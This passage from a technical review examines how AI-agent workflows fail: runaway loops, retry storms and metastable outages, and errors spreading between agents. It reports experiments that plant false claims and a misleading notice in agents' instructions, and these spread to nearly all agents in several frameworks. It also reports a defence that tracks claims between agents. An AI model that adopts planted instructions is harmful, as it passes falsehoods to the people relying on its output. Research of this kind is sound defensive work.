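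The confirmed projects make up 0.7 percent of the collection. This is best read as a minimum, because IAL-SCAN covers only Python and eight frameworks and leaves out loops that are bounded but pointless, as when an agent with a 100-turn limit reads the same file 90 times. However, the researchers judged the loops from code, so they did not show that any of the 68 had run away in use. A spending cap on the developer's account might stop some of them.

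The number of loops the scan missed is unknown. The researchers gave the 264 projects with candidates to a general coding agent and to a language model on its own, then reviewed the 239 places that only those two had flagged. Seven were genuine infinite loops, so IAL-SCAN found at most 91 percent of the loops in those projects (68 of 75). The researchers did not search for misses in the other 6,285 projects. The results also varied between runs: all three produced the same 340 candidates, but the language model's filtering kept 68 of the confirmed loops in the first run, 64 in the second and 60 in the third.

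The coding agent found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, and the plain language model found 23. The comparison is biased toward IAL-SCAN because the 68 loops came from its own findings.

### How an overload outlives its trigger

An unbounded loop mostly hurts whoever pays for it, but many programs repeating their work against the same service can hurt everyone who uses it, even if each program limits its attempts. A thousand agents that each stop after three attempts can still triple the load on a service that is already slow or failing.

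Nearly all the research on this is about ordinary cloud software. Applying it to agents is an inference, though a fairly small one, since a server does the same work whether a fixed rule or a language model triggered the repeated request.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, gave a common framework for this pattern. A system is stable when its load is low enough that it would recover from a temporary overload unaided. It is vulnerable when it can handle its normal load but would not recover unaided from a large enough shock. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a lost server, can push a vulnerable system into a metastable failure, in which a sustaining effect keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. The paper treats the sustaining effect as the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure.

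A system that has failed in this sense can still be very busy. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) describes a server that completes requests at full speed after the clients have stopped waiting for the answers. The server's goodput, or rate of useful work, is zero.

The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* gives an example that could describe the web shop's checkout. A database can answer 300 queries a second and normally receives 280. If the application gets no answer within one second, it retries the query once. Then the network fails for ten seconds.

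When the network comes back, roughly 2,800 queries, ten seconds' worth, arrive at once. The database needs more than nine seconds to process them, so nearly all of them time out and the application sends them again. New queries join the back of the queue and time out too. The application now sends each of the 280 new queries per second twice, which makes a load of 560 per second against a capacity of 300. The queue grows by 260 queries every second, even though the network has recovered and customer demand is no higher than it was that morning.

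Without retries, the database would have had 20 queries a second of spare capacity and would have cleared the backlog in 140 seconds. With retries, which double the load, it can catch up only if demand falls below 150 queries a second, half its capacity. The database is therefore stable below 150 queries a second, vulnerable between 150 and 300, and overloaded above 300 even without a trigger. At 280 it was in the vulnerable range, though it looked healthy on every chart.

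The arithmetic assumes that every query fails during the overload and that the database keeps processing queries nobody is waiting for. A database that dropped abandoned queries would do better.

### The evidence from past outages

Bronson and colleagues drew on simplified versions of failures at Facebook. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for the same pattern elsewhere. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter that they studied from the inside. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had 15 major outages in the preceding decade, and at least four fit the pattern. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

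Retries sustained more than half of the incidents. About 45 percent of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, or previously undetected bugs. Engineers rejected or throttled traffic to recover in over 55 percent of cases.

The high percentage for load shedding is partly a result of how the researchers searched, because they looked for reports that mentioned temporary triggers, growing work and heavy load shedding. They also marked several incidents as only plausible because the reports lacked detail. The survey shows that the pattern recurs in serious outages at many companies, but it can't be used to estimate how often metastable failures happen.

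Huang and colleagues also widened the model to include triggers and sustaining effects that reduce capacity instead of raising load. At Twitter, capacity was reduced by garbage collection, the background work by which a program frees memory it no longer needs. They found that vulnerability is a matter of degree, depending on how close the system is to its limit and on the size and duration of the shock.

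Operators often choose to run vulnerable systems because it is cheaper. A database that handles 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, answers 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

### Predicting the tipping point

Engineers want to find the tipping point before it causes an outage, but load-testing a real service under every combination of queue length, timeout and retry rule would take far too long. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a mathematical model that is quick to run and moving to more realistic tests only where the model predicts trouble.

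The model tracks the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting for a retry, and calculates how both are most likely to change next. It runs in seconds, while a simulation of individual requests takes minutes, an emulation on real cloud machines takes hours, and a stress test of the actual service takes even longer.

In their example, a server handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients that get no answer within 5 seconds retry, up to five times. The researchers raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten simulated minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue could hold only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour, even though new traffic was only half its capacity. The server clears a queue of 35 in about 3.5 seconds, so an accepted request usually gets its answer before the client times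 out. The last request in a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, by which time its client has given up and sent another.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these failures mathematically. The simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and no retries, has no metastable state. If requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them, a full queue always drains; otherwise it stays full. Adding retries creates a second state in which the system can remain for a very long time. In the paper's example, the server again handles 10 requests a second but normally receives 9.5. After a 200-second burst, its queue was still full 600 seconds later. The calculated recovery time rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests.

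The models replace individual timers with averages, and their recovery times can be badly wrong until someone fits the models to simulation data. Even the simulation differed from the emulation, in which the share of retries after the burst was 20 percent higher. Isaacs and colleagues simulated at most three interdependent services. The published examples also use fixed retry rules. For an AI-driven client that may retry, give up or try another tool, the models would need a measured distribution of its behaviour instead.

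### Does a metastable failure have to be an overload?

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (June 2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue that "self-sustaining overload" describes a symptom. They trace the cause to how the components are combined. Each component on its own works to return to normal after a shock, but in doing so it disturbs the next component, and the disturbances form a cycle. They call this a metastable fault.

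In a retry storm, a client resends requests that the server hasn't answered yet, which lengthens the server's queue. The server then spends its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, so the client's newer requests go unanswered and the client resends those too. Whether the fault becomes a failure depends on scheduling, meaning timing and order. If the server answers first attempts before repeats, the client gets enough useful answers to stop resending.

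Their new case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active and monitored each one through a regular signal, or heartbeat. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed their heartbeats. The manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers took much longer to wake than to go to sleep, so the load fell on even fewer servers in the meantime. When the replacements woke up, they were also overloaded and missed their heartbeats. The number of active servers kept rising and falling after the crashed machines had recovered, and neither lost messages nor queueing delays played a part.

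The researchers' redesign delays each sleep command by more than the waking time and heartbeat timeout combined. They proved that the redesign settles, under the simplifying assumption that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are awake. They tested a model of the incident, not the platform's software.

The case weakens the older description less than they suggest, since overloaded servers are part of the cycle. But it does show that a metastable failure can appear as an oscillation instead of a growing queue, so an operator who watches only for long queues could miss it. Much like the manager program, the on-call agent acts on signals that an overloaded server may send late, and its restarts remove capacity before they restore it.

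Farahbakhsh and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a system without such a cycle cannot have a metastable failure. Analysts can therefore look for these cycles before an outage, but the check only works if their diagram includes every relevant component. One earlier incident involved room temperature, which few people would have included. A failed air conditioner made a processor overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. A load balancer, the program that shares requests among servers, then treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work.

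### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day. The fault that started it lasted two hours and 37 minutes.

It began in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, called enactors, apply the plans independently, so if one fails, the others keep working. Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place.

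That night, one enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second enactor's clean-up then deleted that plan because it was so old. This left DynamoDB's regional address with an empty record that none of the enactors could repair. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am.

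EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses a manager program that keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. A machine without a lease can't accept new virtual servers. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

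AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am, engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. The episode closely fits the definition of "metastable", though AWS doesn't use the word. The trigger had gone, but timeouts and repeated attempts kept the manager overloaded until people intervened.

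In the hours that followed, new virtual servers started without working network connections because the system that distributes network settings had a large backlog. That backlog delayed recovery but did not make itself worse. The health checks on load balancers, however, added to their own load. They began testing new servers before the network settings had arrived, so the same server failed one check and passed the next. These alternating results put more load on the health-check system, which slowed the checks and triggered automatic failovers that took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers disabled those failovers at 9:36 am.

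The programs AWS describes followed fixed rules, and no AI model chose a plan or renewed a lease. The outage is still useful evidence for designing AI-enabled workflows, because the same mechanism can arise in any workflow with a time limit, a queue and a retry rule.

### Agent traffic and GitHub in 2026

GitHub, where many developers store and test their code, has reported heavy load from agents. In April, GitHub (2026) wrote that agentic development had "accelerated sharply" since the second half of December 2025. It warned that one request to merge code can touch a dozen internal systems, and that as queues deepen, "retries amplify traffic". In its availability report for May, GitHub again attributed much of its traffic growth to AI-assisted and agentic work. According to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*, the company began a tenfold expansion of capacity in October 2025 and decided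 in February that it needed a thirtyfold one.

On 17 August 2026, GitHub had an outage that lasted seven hours and 47 minutes. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* says it disrupted the company's website, sign-in, automated testing and the coding assistant Copilot. StatusCake's *What Broke GitHub on August 17* explains that the outage began when load balancers in one data centre reached their limits during a new peak in traffic. Main Branch, a software newsletter, traces this to an autoscaling rule that monitored the main service but not the limits of a helper program running beside it.

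At 16:36 UTC, engineers paused the affected load balancers and most services recovered. The service that issues credentials for Copilot did not fully recover until 21:02, almost four and a half hours later. A bug in the code editor VS Code had made the editor retry excessively. Techzine reports that the credential service usually receives 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, but that this rose to between 70,000 and 100,000. GitHub reduced the retries in its own gateway, blocked some requests and then readmitted traffic one location at a time.

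The second part of the outage looks like a metastable failure, although scrapers attacking other parts of the site complicated the recovery. The case that agents caused it is weaker, because the retries that prolonged the outage came from ordinary editor code, though agents plausibly helped raise the traffic to its peak. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* is sceptical even about the pressure from AI traffic. It puts GitHub's growth in load at about 3.5 times over two years and asks why other vendors have not failed under AI traffic too.

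A smaller incident on 10 June shows how a false signal can create work. For 80 minutes, about 9 percent of requests to GitHub's programming interfaces failed because of sporadic sign-in errors. Applications that received a mistaken "unauthorized" response repeatedly went through the sign-in process, which was the correct reaction to that message.

### What the remedies cost

Retries are the most common sustaining effect, so limiting them is the obvious first step. A retry budget caps retries as a share of all requests, rather than allowing a fixed number per failure. The table compares retry rules for the database that can answer 300 queries a second, assuming every query fails at the worst moment.

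| Rule | Worst load when demand is 280 a second | Demand below which it recovers unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Three retries per failure | 1,120 | 75 |
| One retry per failure | 560 | 150 |
| Budget of 10 percent | 308 | 273 |
| Budget of 5 percent | 294 | 286 |
| No retries | 280 | 300 |

A 10 percent retry budget is still slightly too high for a database this close to its limit, but a small dip in demand would now let the database recover. However, if a poor connection loses 15 percent of queries at random on an ordinary day, the budget runs out, and some customers see an error that a second attempt would have avoided.

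Agents make retries harder to count. If a networking library tries each call three times, the harness runs a failing tool three times per request, and the model responds to errors by requesting the tool again, for three requests in total, a single operation is attempted 27 times. The model may also word its later requests differently, so the server cannot recognise them as repeats. A single retry budget has to cover all three layers.

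Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer before each new attempt. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a retry storm, backoff removed the failure without turning any customers away, but answers were slower. They prefer to have the server prioritize first attempts over retries, which avoids the extra wait but requires the server to tell the two apart.

A circuit breaker stops a client from calling a service after repeated failures. After a pause, it lets a trial request through and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds. This gives the service time to clear its queue, but it also turns a partial failure into a total one for that client, because the breaker blocks requests that might have succeeded. If thousands of breakers close again at the same time, their combined traffic can trigger another overload. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, objects more generally to policies that change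 during an overload, because they add a mode of behaviour that engineers rarely see and find hard to reason about. When an open breaker blocks an agent's call, the model might also try a different tool that relies on the same database.

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the rest get a useful answer. It has the best record in real recoveries, and sometimes a modest amount is enough. Alvaro and colleagues freed their stuck server by cutting its traffic from 9.5 requests a second to 8, about 16 percent. With one retry per failure, the web shop's database would have to turn away nearly half its demand. Refusing a query must also take much less work than answering it, or the refusals will add substantial load themselves.

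Refusing requests means choosing which customers to refuse, but Brooker points out that many workloads have no clear order of priority, and that where one exists the business may find it unpalatable. Refusals can also outlast the problem that prompted them. After AWS had restored all its leases, customers kept getting "request limit exceeded" errors from throttles that engineers only began to relax at 11:23 am.

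A short queue sheds load automatically, as in the example where 35 places worked and 150 did not, but it also rejects brief bursts that a longer queue would have absorbed. AWS plans to limit incoming work according to queue length. In its August 2026 availability report, GitHub attributed a 6.4 percent increase in traffic served and a 78 percent drop in the longest delays to overload protection for Git, the system that stores its users' code.

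Everyday metrics can also lead people to undo these protections. Brooker notes that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that reviews its metrics each week may keep adding them and make the system more fragile. The web shop's on-call agent can do this faster, since it is allowed to propose how many times a server retries a database query. If 2 percent of queries fail at random, one retry leaves about one failure in 2,500, and three retries leave about one in six million, so the reviewer would have good reason to approve the change. But the highest demand at which the database can recover would fall from 150 queries a second to 75, and none of the agent's metrics would show this until the next overload.

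## Errors passed from one step or agent to the next

A retry storm multiplies work, but a workflow can also multiply mistakes, even when its servers are idle, because a later step often can't tell a wrong input from a right one. If the on-call agent misreads a log and writes "the database has run out of connections", the reviewer starts from that sentence, and so does the agent on its next turn.

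### What multiplying success rates leaves out

The simplest estimate of a workflow's chance of success multiplies the success rates of its steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formula for task length. If p is the chance that a step succeeds, a model has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, the task can be about 69 steps long at 99 percent accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9 percent, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the feasible task ten times longer.

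The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Each hypothetical case below the first row changes one of these assumptions.

| Case | Chance that a run of 100 steps succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 1 percent chance of error | 37% |
| The same, but a check repairs 80 percent of errors at once | 82% |
| Half the runs have no errors and the other half have a 2 percent error rate | 57% |
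| The error rate rises evenly from 1 to 3 percent during the run | 13% |

In the first three cases, steps go wrong equally often on average, but success rates range from 37 to 82 percent. The 37 percent figure is a useful baseline for comparing real workflows, but a poor forecast of how often they will succeed.

### Models that err more after their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant from turn to turn. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning. They counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so only new mistakes lowered the score.

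All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, so a long context alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training, since a model that has learned to continue text plausibly may follow a history full of errors with more errors. Larger models lasted longer on the task but were no less prone to the effect.

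Self-conditioning starts after the first mistake, so it can't lower the chance of a flawless run, but it makes further mistakes more likely in runs that already contain one. It therefore does more harm to a workflow that can tolerate occasional errors, such as one that averages many readings, than to one that a single error would ruin anyway.

The effect vanished in thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats that finding and also reports that Qwen3 models that fail at the running total could keep an accurate counter if they wrote it out on every turn. The counter is an easier task, because it requires only adding 1 rather than looking up a number and adding it, but writing the figure down also seems to help. In a different test, with 196 dependent tool calls, models lost track of the round number, which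 they never wrote down.

Newer models can still be drawn towards a wrong answer in their context. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted a wrong solution into the conversation, in one version as the model's own earlier reply, then posed the same problem again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38 percent worse on spatial reasoning and 40 percent worse on coding. Gemini could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first, so a little reasoning probably doesn't fully prevent the problem. In tests on small models, raising the number of wrong replies from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14 percent. Training small models on conversations with deliberate errors made them considerably more robust.

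This test measures whether a model repeats a wrong answer to one question, whereas the dictionary task measures self-conditioning, which concerns new errors on later questions. Both results can be true, and stronger models have come out since both tests.

Careful reasoning at a later step does little good if an earlier result is wrong and nobody rechecks it. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted models' failures in long data-analysis tasks by cause. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52 percent of GPT-5.4's failures and 69 percent of Kimi-K2.6's. The largest group consisted of turns that were correct in themselves but built on a wrong intermediate result.

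Telling a model to check its own work is also unreliable. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that correct their reasoning without outside evidence don't reliably improve it and can make it worse. One hypothesis in the survey is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to find through self-correction. If that is right, the problem could grow as models improve.

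### How a false claim becomes a consensus

When agents read one another's messages, a mistake can return to the agent that made it, apparently supported by another agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this process mathematically. The model tracks a single false claim, which may contradict the facts or lack support in the evidence the agent received.

An agent adopts the claim when its output asserts the claim or contains a conclusion or action that would not hold without it. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count. In the model, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t, and coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. A false consensus exists when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a chosen number of consecutive rounds.

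The probability changes from round to round as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that a message from one adopter makes a reader adopt the claim, and δ is the chance that an adopter drops it. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads a message from one adopter has a 37 percent chance of adopting the claim in that round, and an agent that reads messages from four adopters has an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.63⁴).

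The equation treats the four messages as separate attempts at persuasion, but as evidence they may be worth no more than one, because all four agents could have taken the claim from the same source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that repetition is also mistaken for added evidence through memory, when an agent stores an early error and later reads it back as if it were corroboration. If the on-call agent relies on its March note that "adding servers fixed it" and writes a similar note in June, by July it has two notes that agree but rest on a single observation.

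While few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies coverage by about

(1 − δ) + β·ρ(A)

This is the loop gain of the whole network. A is a table of which agent reads which, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. It is 1 for two agents that read each other, 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers, and 4 for five agents that all read one another. The claim spreads if β·ρ(A) is greater than δ. For the shop's agent and reviewer, ρ(A) is 1, so a false diagnosis spreads if the one reading it is more likely to accept it than the one holding it is to drop it.

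In a one-way chain, no output feeds back to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the formula never predicts growth. But in Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain, a planted codeword reached 92 percent of the agents. An error can spoil the final output simply by being passed down the chain, so a low ρ(A) does not mean a workflow is safe.

### What happened to planted errors

To test the equation, the researchers gave a random string, or codeword, to one of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with twenty trials for each layout. The equation's predictions were typically within a few percentage points of the observed coverage. However, a codeword has no meaning, so the test shows how agents copy text, not how a claim persuades them. When the researchers fitted the equation to logs with actual false claims, its typical error was about 17 points.

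They also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. They tried this with teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted the notice, and in the sixth 89 percent did, even though the teams included reviewers. This is close to a worst case, since developers train models to follow their standing instructions.

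A false claim in an ordinary message reached the final output in at most 12 percent of runs in every combination of framework and task except one, where it did so in 47 percent. When the researchers disguised the claim as something legitimate, the share rose to between 77 and 100 percent in five frameworks and between 32 and 52 percent in the sixth.

How far a falsehood spread also depended on where it started. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, a falsehood that began with the coordinator reached every agent. One that began with a worker reached only 10 percent of agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other.

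The paper's evidence that late corrections are harder is weaker. Corrections at step 2 came after an average of one polluted round, and corrections at step 6 came after an average of 3.9. These averages include only what the team wrote before the correction, so they would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

### Stopping a claim between agents

Before passing on a message, Xie and colleagues' defence splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record go through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The operator chooses what happens to claims that do neither. The speed setting passes them on with a warning tag. The strict setting first checks them all against outside evidence, and the balanced setting checks only those from influential agents. A cap on resubmissions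 prevents an endless loop.

The table compares it with three alternatives, with results averaged over three frameworks and both plain and disguised claims. In the first, each agent reviews its own messages. The second blocks whole messages that look unsafe, and the third restricts which agent may act next.

| Defence | Output free of the claim | Output free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable output |
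|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Message blocking | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Route restriction | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim tracking, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Message blocking kept the claim out of most outputs, but mostly because it stopped the team from finishing its work. The speed setting seems to be the best tradeoff, since the strict setting uses almost three times as many tokens to produce five more usable outputs per hundred.

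Some results were worse than the averages. In the LangGraph framework, the speed setting kept only 58 percent of outputs clean against one of the disguises. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, and a company may not have one that covers its own claims.

Detection without blocking barely helped. When the researchers left screening on but turned off blocking, 3 percent of outputs were clean, compared with 2 percent without any defence, and token use was nearly five times as high.

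Even the strict setting did not reduce the network's gain below 1. In LangGraph, it lowered the fitted growth factor from 1.65 per round to 1.07. Under the model, the defence slows the spread enough for a short run to finish before a false consensus forms, but a much longer run might still end in one.

### Chains in which errors faded

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern three months later. Its main experiment tracked hallucinations, the errors that models make unprompted, rather than planted errors. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

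The researchers split every answer into single claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score combines a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, a last-to-first ratio of 0.644. In two-agent chains, the ratio was 0.837.

However, factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Removing claims can lower an answer's hallucination score, which helps explain how both scores could fall. From one agent to the next, 35 percent of the tracked claims became correct, 19 percent became less wrong, about 21 percent stayed wrong and 7 percent got worse. Agents also deleted 11 percent of claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4 percent that had been correct.

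The fall could also be due to which model came last. The published averages show that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always came third. The last answer might score better because two agents had already worked on it, or because LLaMA scores better on this measure.

A smaller comparison that varied the order of the models helps separate the effect of the chain from that of the final model. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.332 when it came last, compared with 0.422 when it came first. By this rough estimate, about 0.09 of the 0.15 fall came from the chain and the rest from the choice of final model. Errors did fade, but the effect of passing an answer along was probably closer to 20 percent than 36 percent.

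### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2-fold. This can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed 53 percent of the study's tasks, and 17 times that would be over 900 percent.

The figure is a "trace-level" factor, which uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The paper also defines a task-level factor, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and estimates it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table shows the trace-level factor beside failure ratios calculated from the average success rates.

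| Layout | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent agents also never exchange messages, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. So the 17.2 figure can't be evidence that errors grow as they pass from agent to agent, though the paper's introduction suggests this by attributing the figure to "unchecked error propagation".

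*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows mathematically that if n agents make independent errors, and any error that remains at the end causes the task to fail, the team's failure probability is at most n times that of one agent. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used no more than four agents, so even under these strict conditions, failures could rise at most fourfold, not 17-fold.

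The trace-level factor also did not predict success by itself once the researchers had accounted for the other properties of a team. They also found that teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average, while independent agents made 4.6 percent more. Yet the teams that checked succeeded about as often as a single agent overall. Catching errors used up effort that a single agent could spend on the task itself.

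### Debate among copies of one model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether debate between several agents improves their answers. The study used three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each team consisted of ten copies of one model. The copies exchanged their reasoning over three rounds, then voted on answers to hard mathematics and knowledge questions. In the comparison condition, the model revised its answer without seeing any others.

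Debate was never more accurate than this isolated self-correction, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The researchers describe three ways in which it failed:

- Agents went over to the majority's answer without good reason. In the worst case, they adopted it 85.5 percent of the time.
- Other agents' reasoning unsettled answers that had been right, at a rate of up to 70 percent.
- The vote discarded correct answers that some agents had found. Always picking a correct answer when one existed would have raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points.

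Agents already conformed heavily when each saw only two others, and they conformed more when the first answers were more varied. This casts some doubt on the idea that a team benefits from starting with different opinions.

The result covers small models without assigned roles or a coordinator, so it may not hold for other kinds of debate. It is also consistent with the evidence that self-correction is unreliable, because revising alone can work better than debate without improving on the first answer.

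### Why the results differ, and what researchers have tested

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of error measure. Jamshidi and colleagues' three-agent chain beat a single agent on hallucination score (0.272 against 0.417) but did worse on factual accuracy (0.769 against 0.792). Kim and colleagues' independent agents have an amplification factor of 17.2 or about 1.2, depending on the definition. Comparing two such studies requires knowing whether each counts false claims, agents that hold them, failed tasks or tokens.

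The kind of error also matters. When Xie and colleagues compared plain and disguised claims in the same frameworks, the disguised claims spoiled a much larger share of outputs. That may explain much of the gap between their results and Jamshidi's, because nobody disguises an ordinary hallucination. But a model's mistakes are often fluent and confident, which could also disguise them, and nobody has yet shown whether accidental errors behave more like the plain claims or the disguised ones.

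Kim and colleagues provide the best test of how the task affects a team's performance. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and found that a coordinated team of agents did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis but 50 percent worse at planning in Minecraft. A financial question splits into parts that agents can research separately, while each step in crafting an object depends on the one before. Because these figures compare success rates, they show when a team outperforms a single agent but not how errors pass between agents.

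To isolate the effect of layout, Xie and colleagues changed only the connections between the agents in the codeword experiment. Final coverage was high in every layout, ranging from 82 percent in a chain with some two-way links to 100 percent with a coordinator. Layout alone doesn't determine the outcome, however, since CrewAI and LangGraph both use a coordinator, but disguised claims succeeded at most about half as often in CrewAI as in LangGraph.

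There is less evidence on similarity between models. Bertalanič and Fortuna studied only identical copies, and Jamshidi and colleagues' main chains used a different model at every step. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, and without one they scored 2 points higher. But adding a weaker model changes a team's ability as well as its variety. A fair test would compare single-model and mixed teams of equal ability and follow the same false claim through both. Shared blind spots are a good reason to expect mixed teams to do better, but Shimao and colleagues' mixed committees amplified small differences faster than committees of identical models.

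Access to outside evidence is perhaps the most plausible explanation, but the studies test it only indirectly. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a single model that could retrieve documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain. Xie and colleagues' defence kept only 14 percent of outputs clean without its screening and verification, but removing these steps took away both the outside checks and the comparison with earlier claims. Neither study tested the same chain of agents with and without access to evidence.

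The web shop could run that experiment on its test copy by planting a wrong diagnosis in the agent's notes and counting how often the reviewer approves the resulting change. It could do this first with the current set-up, where the reviewer has no metrics and so can't catch a misread log, and then with the raw metrics in the reviewer's context.

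## Loops that change what they measure

Raw metrics help the shop's reviewer only while they still measure what they did before the agent began acting on them. The same problem arises more slowly when a company retrains a model on data that the model's own decisions have shaped.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

When a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, they seem to confirm the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

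They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when people live with that model's decisions. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

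- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data shift when the model changes. If two sets of settings are a distance d apart, their data are at most ε·d apart.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones.
- β, the smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change by one unit.

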